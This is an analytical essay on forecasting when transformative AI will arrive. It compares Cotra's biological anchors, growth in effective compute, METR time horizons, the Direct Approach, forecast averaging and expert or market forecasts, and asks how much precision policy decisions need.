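Crox based the lower requirement on the performance of recent AI systems rather than on biology. He estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had used about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, measured against 2022 algorithms, and could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had guessed that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more compute. Applying that guess to Crox's starting point of 2.5% puts full automation at about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, compared with Davidson's original setting of 10^36.

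Both inputs are uncertain. Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable for the systems of 2024. With 1% and a gap of eight orders of magnitude, the requirement rises to 10^35 FLOP. Together with slower growth, that puts the date in the mid-2030s.

A forecaster who had corrected all the growth rates but kept the old requirement would therefore have predicted about 2034. That is much better than the 2050s, so Alexander is right that the growth rates caused much of the error. But it doesn't support his stronger claim that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to today's.

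### Which anchors have developers passed?

Each anchor estimates the compute needed with 2020 algorithms, so it should be compared with effective compute, which adjusts for algorithmic progress since then. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Six years of growth at 3.6-fold a year brings training runs to about 6 × 10^26 FLOP by mid-2026, and growth at 10.7-fold a year brings effective compute to about 4 × 10^29 FLOP.

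If nobody has yet built a transformative model, each anchor should lose weight according to how much of its distribution lies below that level:

new weight ∝ old weight × P(R > C, if the anchor is right)

As before, R and C are the logarithms of the requirement and of effective compute. In the table, each anchor is assumed to have a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude and is cut off below 10^24 FLOP.

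| Anchor | Median, in FLOP | Position of effective compute in mid-2026 | Weight in 2020 | Weight now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | Past it by 1.7 orders of magnitude | 5% | 2% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | Short by 1.3 | 20% | 16% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | Short by 3.8 | 10% | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | Short by 4.8 | 30% | 32% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | Short by 8.3 | 15% | 17% |
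| Evolution | 10^41 | Short by 11.3 | 10% | 11% |
| More than any anchor | None | Unknown | 10% | 11% |

Effective compute has passed only the lifetime median, and only if algorithms have improved faster than Cotra assumed. At the slow rate Cotra assumed, it would be about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, below all the medians. Raw computation is still less than a tenth of the lifetime median.

The lifetime anchor may not have failed under Cotra's definition either. Under that definition, a well-funded team has two to five years to make the best use of the computation, and on these figures effective compute reached 10^28 only in late 2024.

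Six years without a transformative model rule out about 12% of the probability and raise the median requirement from about 10^35 to just under 10^36 FLOP, so the anchors have barely been tested. The corrected growth rate matters far more, because growth of 10.7-fold a year would close the remaining gap of about six orders of magnitude in only six years.

#### Smaller models than the formula expected

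DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that the number of training examples should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, an exponent of 1.0, whereas Cotra used 0.8. Correcting the exponent would add about one order of magnitude to the compute estimates from the neural network anchors.

A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* drew the opposite lesson from the same study. The commenter argued that an animal can't double its experience without living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, so brains may be larger than they would need to be if they had more data. A machine with plenty of data might therefore match people at a much smaller size. Another commenter objected that larger models learn faster from new data, and that this ability matters most for human-level AI.

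Today's models are far smaller than Cotra's formula predicted. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she estimates that a frontier model uses perhaps 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token (a word or part of a word). A person reads roughly five tokens a second, so the model uses about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per subjective second. Her formula used 10^16, about 5,000 times more.

The systems developers built are close in size to the small models she thought might make the lifetime anchor right. This is a reason to take the lifetime anchor more seriously than the table suggests, though it doesn't prove that such systems can reach human level.

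### Do task lengths settle the horizon?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks. It defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Alexander used these results to choose between Cotra's effective horizons. When he wrote, models could do most tasks that take a person seconds, were progressing through those that take hours, and were close to doing those that take a day. They were still not AGI, so he ruled out the anchor with a horizon of seconds. He also doubted the one with a horizon of years, because most human projects take less than a year or can be divided into parts that do.

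METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon describes how long a model works between feedback signals during training. If the short-horizon anchor is right, a developer can train a model mostly on short examples and still get one that handles long tasks. A model that learned mainly by predicting the next word and can now do hours of work is evidence for that anchor. The anchor's median compute estimate is still more than an order of magnitude away.

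Since about 2024, however, developers have trained models by reinforcement learning as well as next-word prediction. In reinforcement learning, a model may work through a long problem before it receives a signal of success or failure. One participant in the discussion of Alexander's essay roughly guessed that this training is a thousand to a million times less efficient than next-word prediction. Taken literally, that range matches Cotra's medium band of about a thousand to a million seconds per signal, which suggests that developers are combining short horizons with medium ones.

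Newer models have already made Alexander's description out of date. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and put the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The result makes long-horizon training look less necessary for software work, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of work. In August 2026, Cotra judged that AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, because agents lacked the necessary reliability and judgement.

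### Cotra's own revisions

In 2020, Cotra's best guess for the probability of transformative AI by 2036 was 18%. By 2022, she had raised it to 35%, and she put the probability at 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) summarised the change in her median.

She revised the forecast because she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, thought short-horizon training more likely to be enough, and found progress surprisingly fast. She weighed these reasons against possible regulation and the huge investments required. She also wrote that most of the changes came from thinking and talking about the subject more, rather than from events. The revision is therefore weaker evidence against the 2020 model than a failed prediction would be, but it shows that she no longer trusted some of the model's inputs.

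Her recent forecasts have also turned out too cautious. In January 2026 she predicted what AI would achieve that year. By March, when she was working at METR, she considered her software forecasts "much too conservative" (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

In August Cotra scored ten other predictions, two for each of five subjects. In each pair, she had given AI about an 80% chance of managing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. Several AI systems had already got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One of Anthropic's models had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, and she thought it had learned the game with less computation than a ten-year-old's brain would use. It was still unclear whether AI could plan a child's birthday party, and nobody had used AI to produce a really good text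 adventure from a one-paragraph request. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

She did not think this should automatically raise her odds for more extreme events, because she had chosen tasks that are easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. But her odds for more extreme events were already high. According to a summary of the post on Planned Obsolescence, in January she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research within the year. In 2020, she had given transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031.

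### Who was right?

Alexander defends the model by arguing that more computation did drive progress, and that progress was smooth enough to measure. He sees only two sharp changes in the trends. Training runs began growing faster around 2010, which Cotra knew about, and task lengths began growing faster around 2024, when developers taught models to use more computation while answering. He doesn't think the second change was the kind Yudkowsky had in mind, which would make the old measurements useless.

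One critic answered that it was that kind of shift. By the critic's figures, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, only two or three times as much as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes, about sixty times GPT-4's 3.5 minutes. A later correction changed the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

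The critic has a point, because training computation was a poor guide to what happened between those two models. A defender of the model replied that computation used when answering gave about two years of progress almost for free, but that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person, so developers can't keep extending them. The new training could also be counted as algorithmic progress, but the framework's survival is less impressive if forecasters can count any improvement that way after the event.

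Yudkowsky suspected that even a brain-sized GPT model would mostly stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. That view did worse, because later systems went much further. His defenders can say that developers also changed the training and that nobody has built a brain-sized GPT model, so plain scaling was never fully tested. Even so, the best systems are still large neural networks trained in broadly similar ways, and Karnofsky's expectation of something fairly similar to GPT fits that better.

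Current forecasts suggest that Yudkowsky was right about the direction of Cotra's error. Alexander credits him with a good argument that either existing methods would succeed quickly or researchers would find better ones before 2050. But predicting that human-level AI would arrive before 2050 is easier than predicting how much earlier. Yudkowsky also gave no median or probabilities, so nobody can calculate how much better his forecast was.

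Some critics suspect that Cotra would not have forecast a much earlier date, whatever the inputs. They think social pressure favoured a respectable date, and that she would have offset a higher figure for algorithms by adjusting something else. Alexander looked into this and found it less convincing than he had expected, because she had used the only suitable study available and most of her other inputs were reasonable. A critic replied that her 2022 update listed about five changes that shortened the forecast, none of which simply raised the algorithmic figure. Hobbhahn reached an earlier date that year with the same anchors, so Cotra clearly could have done so too, but this doesn't show why she chose the later one.

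Forecasters who kept Cotra's method of dividing a gap in effective compute by a growth rate have mostly replaced her biological anchors. For example, the AI Futures forecasters use METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute AI will need, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). This suggests that the division was the useful part of Bio Anchors. Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors remains unanswered, since growth data can't be used to tell whether the brain's computation has anything to do with how much compute AI needs.

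### What nobody can score yet

There is no agreement that human-level AI has arrived, so anyone who says Cotra's date was wrong is still comparing her forecast with other forecasts. Suppose a rival had given a 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, where Cotra gave about 10%. Arrival by then would favour the rival by three to one, while no arrival would favour Cotra by only about 1.3 to one.

Six years of fast growth can't contradict Karnofsky's range of 25% to 75% for 2060. His range for 2036 is easier to challenge, because its upper end was 50% and anyone who accepts Crox's date should now assign a probability well above that.

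We could learn much more about the anchors in the next few years than we did in the last six. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, it will reach 10^36 FLOP around the end of 2032. If no one has built human-level AI by then, the short-horizon anchor's weight would fall to about 2% and the medium-horizon anchor's to about 22%. The chance that all six anchors were too low would rise from Cotra's 10% to about 23%.

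## What to rely on when the estimates disagree

Anyone making a decision in 2026 has to choose how to use estimates that differ by many orders of magnitude, or what to use instead, without waiting until 2032 to see which of Cotra's anchors are still plausible.

### Keep every estimate and weight it

Cotra kept all six anchors and gave each a weight. Epoch AI did much the same with whole forecasts when it reviewed published timeline models and combined its staff's subjective weights for them.

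Research on combining forecasts gives some support to this approach. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the idea to an ox-weighing competition that Francis Galton visited in 1906, where the average of 787 guesses came very close to the ox's real weight. Forecasters have since compared many ways of combining predictions and found simple averages very hard to beat. In the M4 competition, which used 100,000 data series, an equal-weight average came third on the yearly series. Economists call the success of simple averages the forecast combination puzzle, because weights fitted to each method's past accuracy should in theory do better.

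A small example shows why they often don't. Take two unbiased forecasts whose errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance σ₁₂. The best weight on the first is

w = (σ₂² − σ₁₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂)

If two sources have typical errors of 10 and 12 years, with a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the more accurate source is about 0.68. The combined forecast then has a typical error of 9.3 years, compared with 9.5 years for equal weights, so knowing the best weight exactly would reduce the typical error by less than three months. A forecaster has to estimate the weight from past errors, and an estimate that is off by more than 0.18 does worse than equal weights. With fewer than about 22 past forecasts from each source, the estimate will typically be off by more than that.

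*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) attributes the puzzle more to how researchers build and test combinations. Researchers usually fit each model before fitting the weights, and the standard tests then have little power to detect a better set of weights. In one simulation, the best weight on one of two models was 0.25, but with fewer than 1,000 observations, the test detected the advantage over equal weights less than half the time. Fitting the models and weights together, where feasible, avoids this problem. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reviews other causes, including changes in the underlying process and candidate forecasts so weak that the best weights are nearly equal.

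Nobody can weight the estimates by past accuracy, because none of the sources has a record of predicting human-level AI. Equal weights are a reasonable default, and they change Cotra's forecast little. They would give each of her six anchors 15% and keep her 10% for requirements above all six. If each anchor has a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, the median stays at about 10^35 FLOP, and the chance that 10^30 FLOP is enough rises from 14% to 20%.

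Combining forecasts works badly when they rely on the same information, as several of the anchors do. Adding poor forecasts also makes the result worse. According to Wang and colleagues, mixing probability distributions from people who disagree produces a wider distribution, which can be underconfident even if each person was well calibrated. The extra width helps if they were all overconfident. Forecasters can drop the distributions with the highest and lowest averages, which narrows the mixture, or drop the middle ones, which widens it.

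The main weakness of weighting is that it can't add a missing hypothesis. Bayesian model averaging, which Cotra's mixture resembles, assumes that one of the models is true. If none is, new evidence only shifts weight towards the least bad one. Cotra reserves 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are too low, but nothing for the possibility that the compute requirement is unrelated to any of them.

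### Estimate the requirement without biology

Matthew Barnett, who had criticised Cotra's growth inputs, later helped develop a method that doesn't use the brain as a reference point, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach. It starts from scaling laws, which are formulas for predicting how a network's performance improves with more training (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023, *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*).

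They reason that if a model can imitate an expert's work over a long stretch, and a trained judge can't tell the difference, the model can do that work. Let D be the gap between the model's error at predicting text and the lowest error any predictor could achieve. D also measures how much evidence each word gives an ideal judge that a machine wrote it. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge typically needs about

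n = ln(100)/D

words. If D is 0.2, that is 23 words, and if D is 0.005, it is about 920. More training compute reduces D, so a scaling law gives the compute needed to pass as human for any chosen length. The answer is an upper bound because a system might do the job without imitating anyone so closely.

The bound is very sensitive to the chosen length. With the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, D falls by about 30% for each tenfold increase in compute. Passing as human for ten times as long therefore takes about 6.5 more orders of magnitude of compute, almost as much as the gap between Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon medians. The method also extrapolates the law far beyond the models used to fit it. A model could match human text closely on average and still fail at the few steps that matter most in a piece of research.

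One contributor to *A proposed method for forecasting AI* used this kind of reasoning to conclude that 10^40 FLOP was a reasonable hard upper limit with 2022 algorithms, and gave a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP. In a reply under *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a defender of the approach estimated the requirement at about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude.

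If algorithms improved threefold a year, Barnett's estimate of 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms is equivalent to about 3 × 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, one order of magnitude below Cotra's medium-horizon median. This is some evidence that her central estimate was not wildly wrong, but the two estimates are not independent, since Barnett had studied her report closely. Leaving out biology also did not remove much uncertainty. Barnett's standard deviation of three orders of magnitude gives a 90% range of about ten orders of magnitude, from 10^27 to 10^37 FLOP.

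Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, released in May 2023, uses projections of spending, hardware and algorithms to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. Epoch AI warned that the output did not represent the authors' overall views. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* tests the model with predictions from the 2022 tournament on existential risk. With those forecasters' figures for spending and algorithmic progress, the model still implies transformative AI by 2070, but the forecasters gave that less than a 20% chance. They probably rejected the model's assumptions, so better data on growth would not have settled the disagreement.

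The Direct Approach now has a minor place in the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses Cotra's and Davidson's models at some length but mentions the Direct Approach only in a footnote. Language models drafted most of this review, and the research organisation RAND published it after its researchers had checked it. Recent training methods also make the approach less informative, because a scaling law for text prediction does not measure the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The approach's upper bound could still be valid, but far above the compute actually needed.

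### Extrapolate what AI can do

A forecaster can also ignore the compute requirement and extend a trend in performance. METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure for this. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. They then fitted a curve for each model:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

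Here t is the time a person takes and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so the model succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, its time horizon. The time horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). For models from 2024 alone, the doubling time was 143 days, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

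The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026, the lowest value consistent with METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, and extends it at these rates. A working month is 167 hours and a working year is about 2,000.

| Doubling time | Horizon of one working month | Horizon of one working year |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 143 days | Mid-2027 | End of 2028 |
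| 89 days | Early 2027 | End of 2027 |

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' own extrapolation had AI reaching a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Even the slowest rate in the table now gives an earlier date.

These dates are much closer together than those from the anchors because the starting range is narrower. People who disagree about how long a task human-level AI must handle might say anything from a week to ten years, which is less than three orders of magnitude. The growth rates are similar, since task length takes between about ten months and 1.9 years to grow tenfold, much like effective compute.

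That range also depends on judgement, because the time a person takes varies with who does the task. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At a doubling time of 207 days, choosing one group over the other moves the forecast by 16 to 28 months. Requiring models to succeed 80% of the time makes their horizons four to six times shorter, which adds about another 16 months.

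Kwa and colleagues also scored tasks for "messiness", which includes features such as a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This is fairly good evidence that the trend isn't confined to the tidiest tasks, but weaker evidence about work outside software, where horizons can differ greatly.

METR's more immediate problem is that its tasks are too short for current models. The longest tasks in the original set take people about 30 hours, and measurements above 16 hours are already unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. Timing three people on each of ten month-long tasks would take about 5,000 hours, twice as long as all the human attempts in the original study combined. Until someone pays for that, forecasters have to extrapolate over the range where they most need measurements.

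### Ask a panel or a market

Panels and prediction platforms let forecasters weigh all this evidence. Platforms such as Metaculus also have good records on well-specified, short-term questions. But their current forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
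| AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | June 2026 | AI beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | June 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
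| AI Futures | April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 |

The researchers' figures come from a survey that Sarma and colleagues describe. The Forecasting Research Institute published its medians in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its superforecasters have excellent records on short-term questions. Metaculus's dates come from its list of questions on AGI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead gave the two AI Futures medians in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

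The institute's median date of 2050 assumes that most of its panellists will agree that AGI exists before 2100. The panel gave that a median 80% chance. Someone who accepts both numbers gives about a 40% chance by 2050, so their unconditional median is later.

None of these groups has a track record of forecasting human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 past AI predictions that found no difference between experts' and non-experts' forecasts. Skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to this question, since superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament still disagreed about AI risk after months of structured discussion. Markets have further problems because a bet on a distant date ties up money for years, and thin trading makes prices easier to manipulate.

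The forecasts have also changed considerably. Metaculus's median for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and the researchers' estimate of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the one in a survey the year before. Sarma and colleagues treat the shift towards earlier dates as a strong signal because it appears across several methods. But the people who use these methods read one another's work and watch the same AI releases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had changed their forecasts independently. The size of the change since 2020 also gives reason to doubt that the current Metaculus median will last.

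#### Different events or different opinions?

Some of the gaps in the table would remain if everyone agreed about the future of AI. The two dates from the 2023 survey are 69 years apart, even though both came from the same population of researchers. A machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do every job, but full automation also requires businesses to adopt it. The size of the gap suggests that the wording of the questions had a large effect as well. Metaculus's two dates are about four years apart, and the earlier one is for an easier event.

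Comparing people who answered the same question gives a better measure of real disagreement. The institute's experts and superforecasters differ by three years, and the two AI Futures medians by two. But these gaps are between typical or closely associated forecasters, and individuals can be much further apart. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

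The forecasts from the institute's experts and from Metaculus for the "first general AI system" are about 18 years apart. Nobody can tell how much of that gap comes from different definitions and how much from different opinions without asking the same people both questions. Definitions probably explain a good part of it, because Metaculus needs criteria that someone can check, which tends to make the target narrower and easier to reach. Full automation of coding is a third event, and could arrive years before AI that can do every office job.

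Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a system with the ability exists, organisations use it widely, and it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who expects AGI in 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

Forecasts also depend on the choice of model. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), improvements to the group's model moved its median forecast for full automation of coding by roughly three to five years, more than the new evidence had. The forecasters had learned little about AI in the meantime, so there is reason to allow for similar future revisions.

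### Give no number

Some analysts think a number this uncertain does more harm than good. One participant in the debate over Alexander's essay described a 2015 assignment to estimate the size of the 2025 market for carbon-fibre car parts. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by more than a factor of 1,000. He refused to choose one, explained why, and gave his employers a flowchart of what might happen and how they could respond.

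Sarma and colleagues recommend something similar for AI. They compare it with military planning, in which governments prepare even for an unlikely attack because its consequences would be severe. They favour measures that would be useful whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as the expertise to test AI systems. They would keep reviewing measures that depend on the date, and choose in advance which developments should prompt a reassessment. Two of their examples are AI completing multi-week software projects without help and AI automating more than half of AI research.

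Planning around scenarios without assigning them probabilities avoids false precision and lets planners start before experts agree. But planners can't prepare for everything. When they spend money on one scenario and ignore another, they are acting as though the first is likely or harmful enough to justify the cost. Leaving out the probability makes that judgement harder for others to check.

Signs can also have no effect or come too late. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests designed to last for years, without any dramatic change in policy. They therefore advise against automatic tripwires. If the shortest forecasts are right, there may be too little time between a sign and the event to build anything.

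### Two decisions with the same forecast

How much precision a forecaster needs depends on the decision. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion now on preparations that would prevent $10 billion of damage if human-level AI arrived within ten years, but would be worthless if it arrived later. Ignoring other considerations, the government should spend the money if the chance of arrival within ten years is above 10%, so it doesn't need a forecast of the exact year.

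Now suppose the government can instead hire a large team of inspectors, but for only three years, and the team is useful only if human-level AI arrives during that time. The government therefore needs to know when to hire them.

The table applies Cotra's anchors to both decisions. It uses the anchors' weights after six years without a transformative model, a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude for each anchor, and effective compute of 4 × 10^29 FLOP in mid-2026.

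| Yearly growth in effective compute | Chance that compute is enough by mid-2036 | Best three-year period centres on | Chance that compute becomes enough in that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 30% | 2037 | 11% |
| 3.6 times | 44% | 2034 | 15% |
| 10.7 times | 75% | Late 2030 | 27% |

These are the chances that developers can afford the computation. The government still has to multiply them by q, the chance that developers succeed once they can afford it. The result stays above 10% if q is above about a third at the slowest growth rate, or above about 13% at the fastest. A wide range of requirements can therefore settle the first decision for anyone who puts q above about a third.

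Most of the other forecasts support the same conclusion. Metaculus gives more than a 50% chance that the first general AI system, as it defines one, will arrive by then. The forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts is closer to the threshold. If their 40% chance by 2050 were spread evenly over the years from 2026, it would come to about 17% within ten years, but if they expect most of it in the 2040s, the figure could fall below 10%. The government should ask them for the ten-year probability directly. Davidson's 8% for 2036 would also be a reason not to spend the money, although he deliberately left out how capable AI has become.

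The answer is clear mainly because the threshold is low. If the preparations cost $4 billion, the chance would have to exceed 40% to justify them. The same evidence would no longer settle the question, because with q at 0.8, the chance is 24% at the slowest growth rate and 60% at the fastest.

The range is almost useless for the inspectors. Even if the government knew the growth rate, the best three-year period it could choose would miss the date at least 73% of the time. It doesn't know the rate, and the best period moves by more than six years between the top and bottom rows. The single most likely year has only a 9% chance of being right at the fastest rate and a 5% chance at 3.6-fold growth.

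The government might do better to change the second decision than to look for a better forecast. It could pay a smaller amount to recruit and train inspectors who can start at short notice, then watch time horizons and the share of AI research that AI carries out. It would then have to recognise the signs early enough rather than predict a year, which is still difficult but doesn't depend on knowing whether human-level AI requires 10^30 or 10^40 FLOP.
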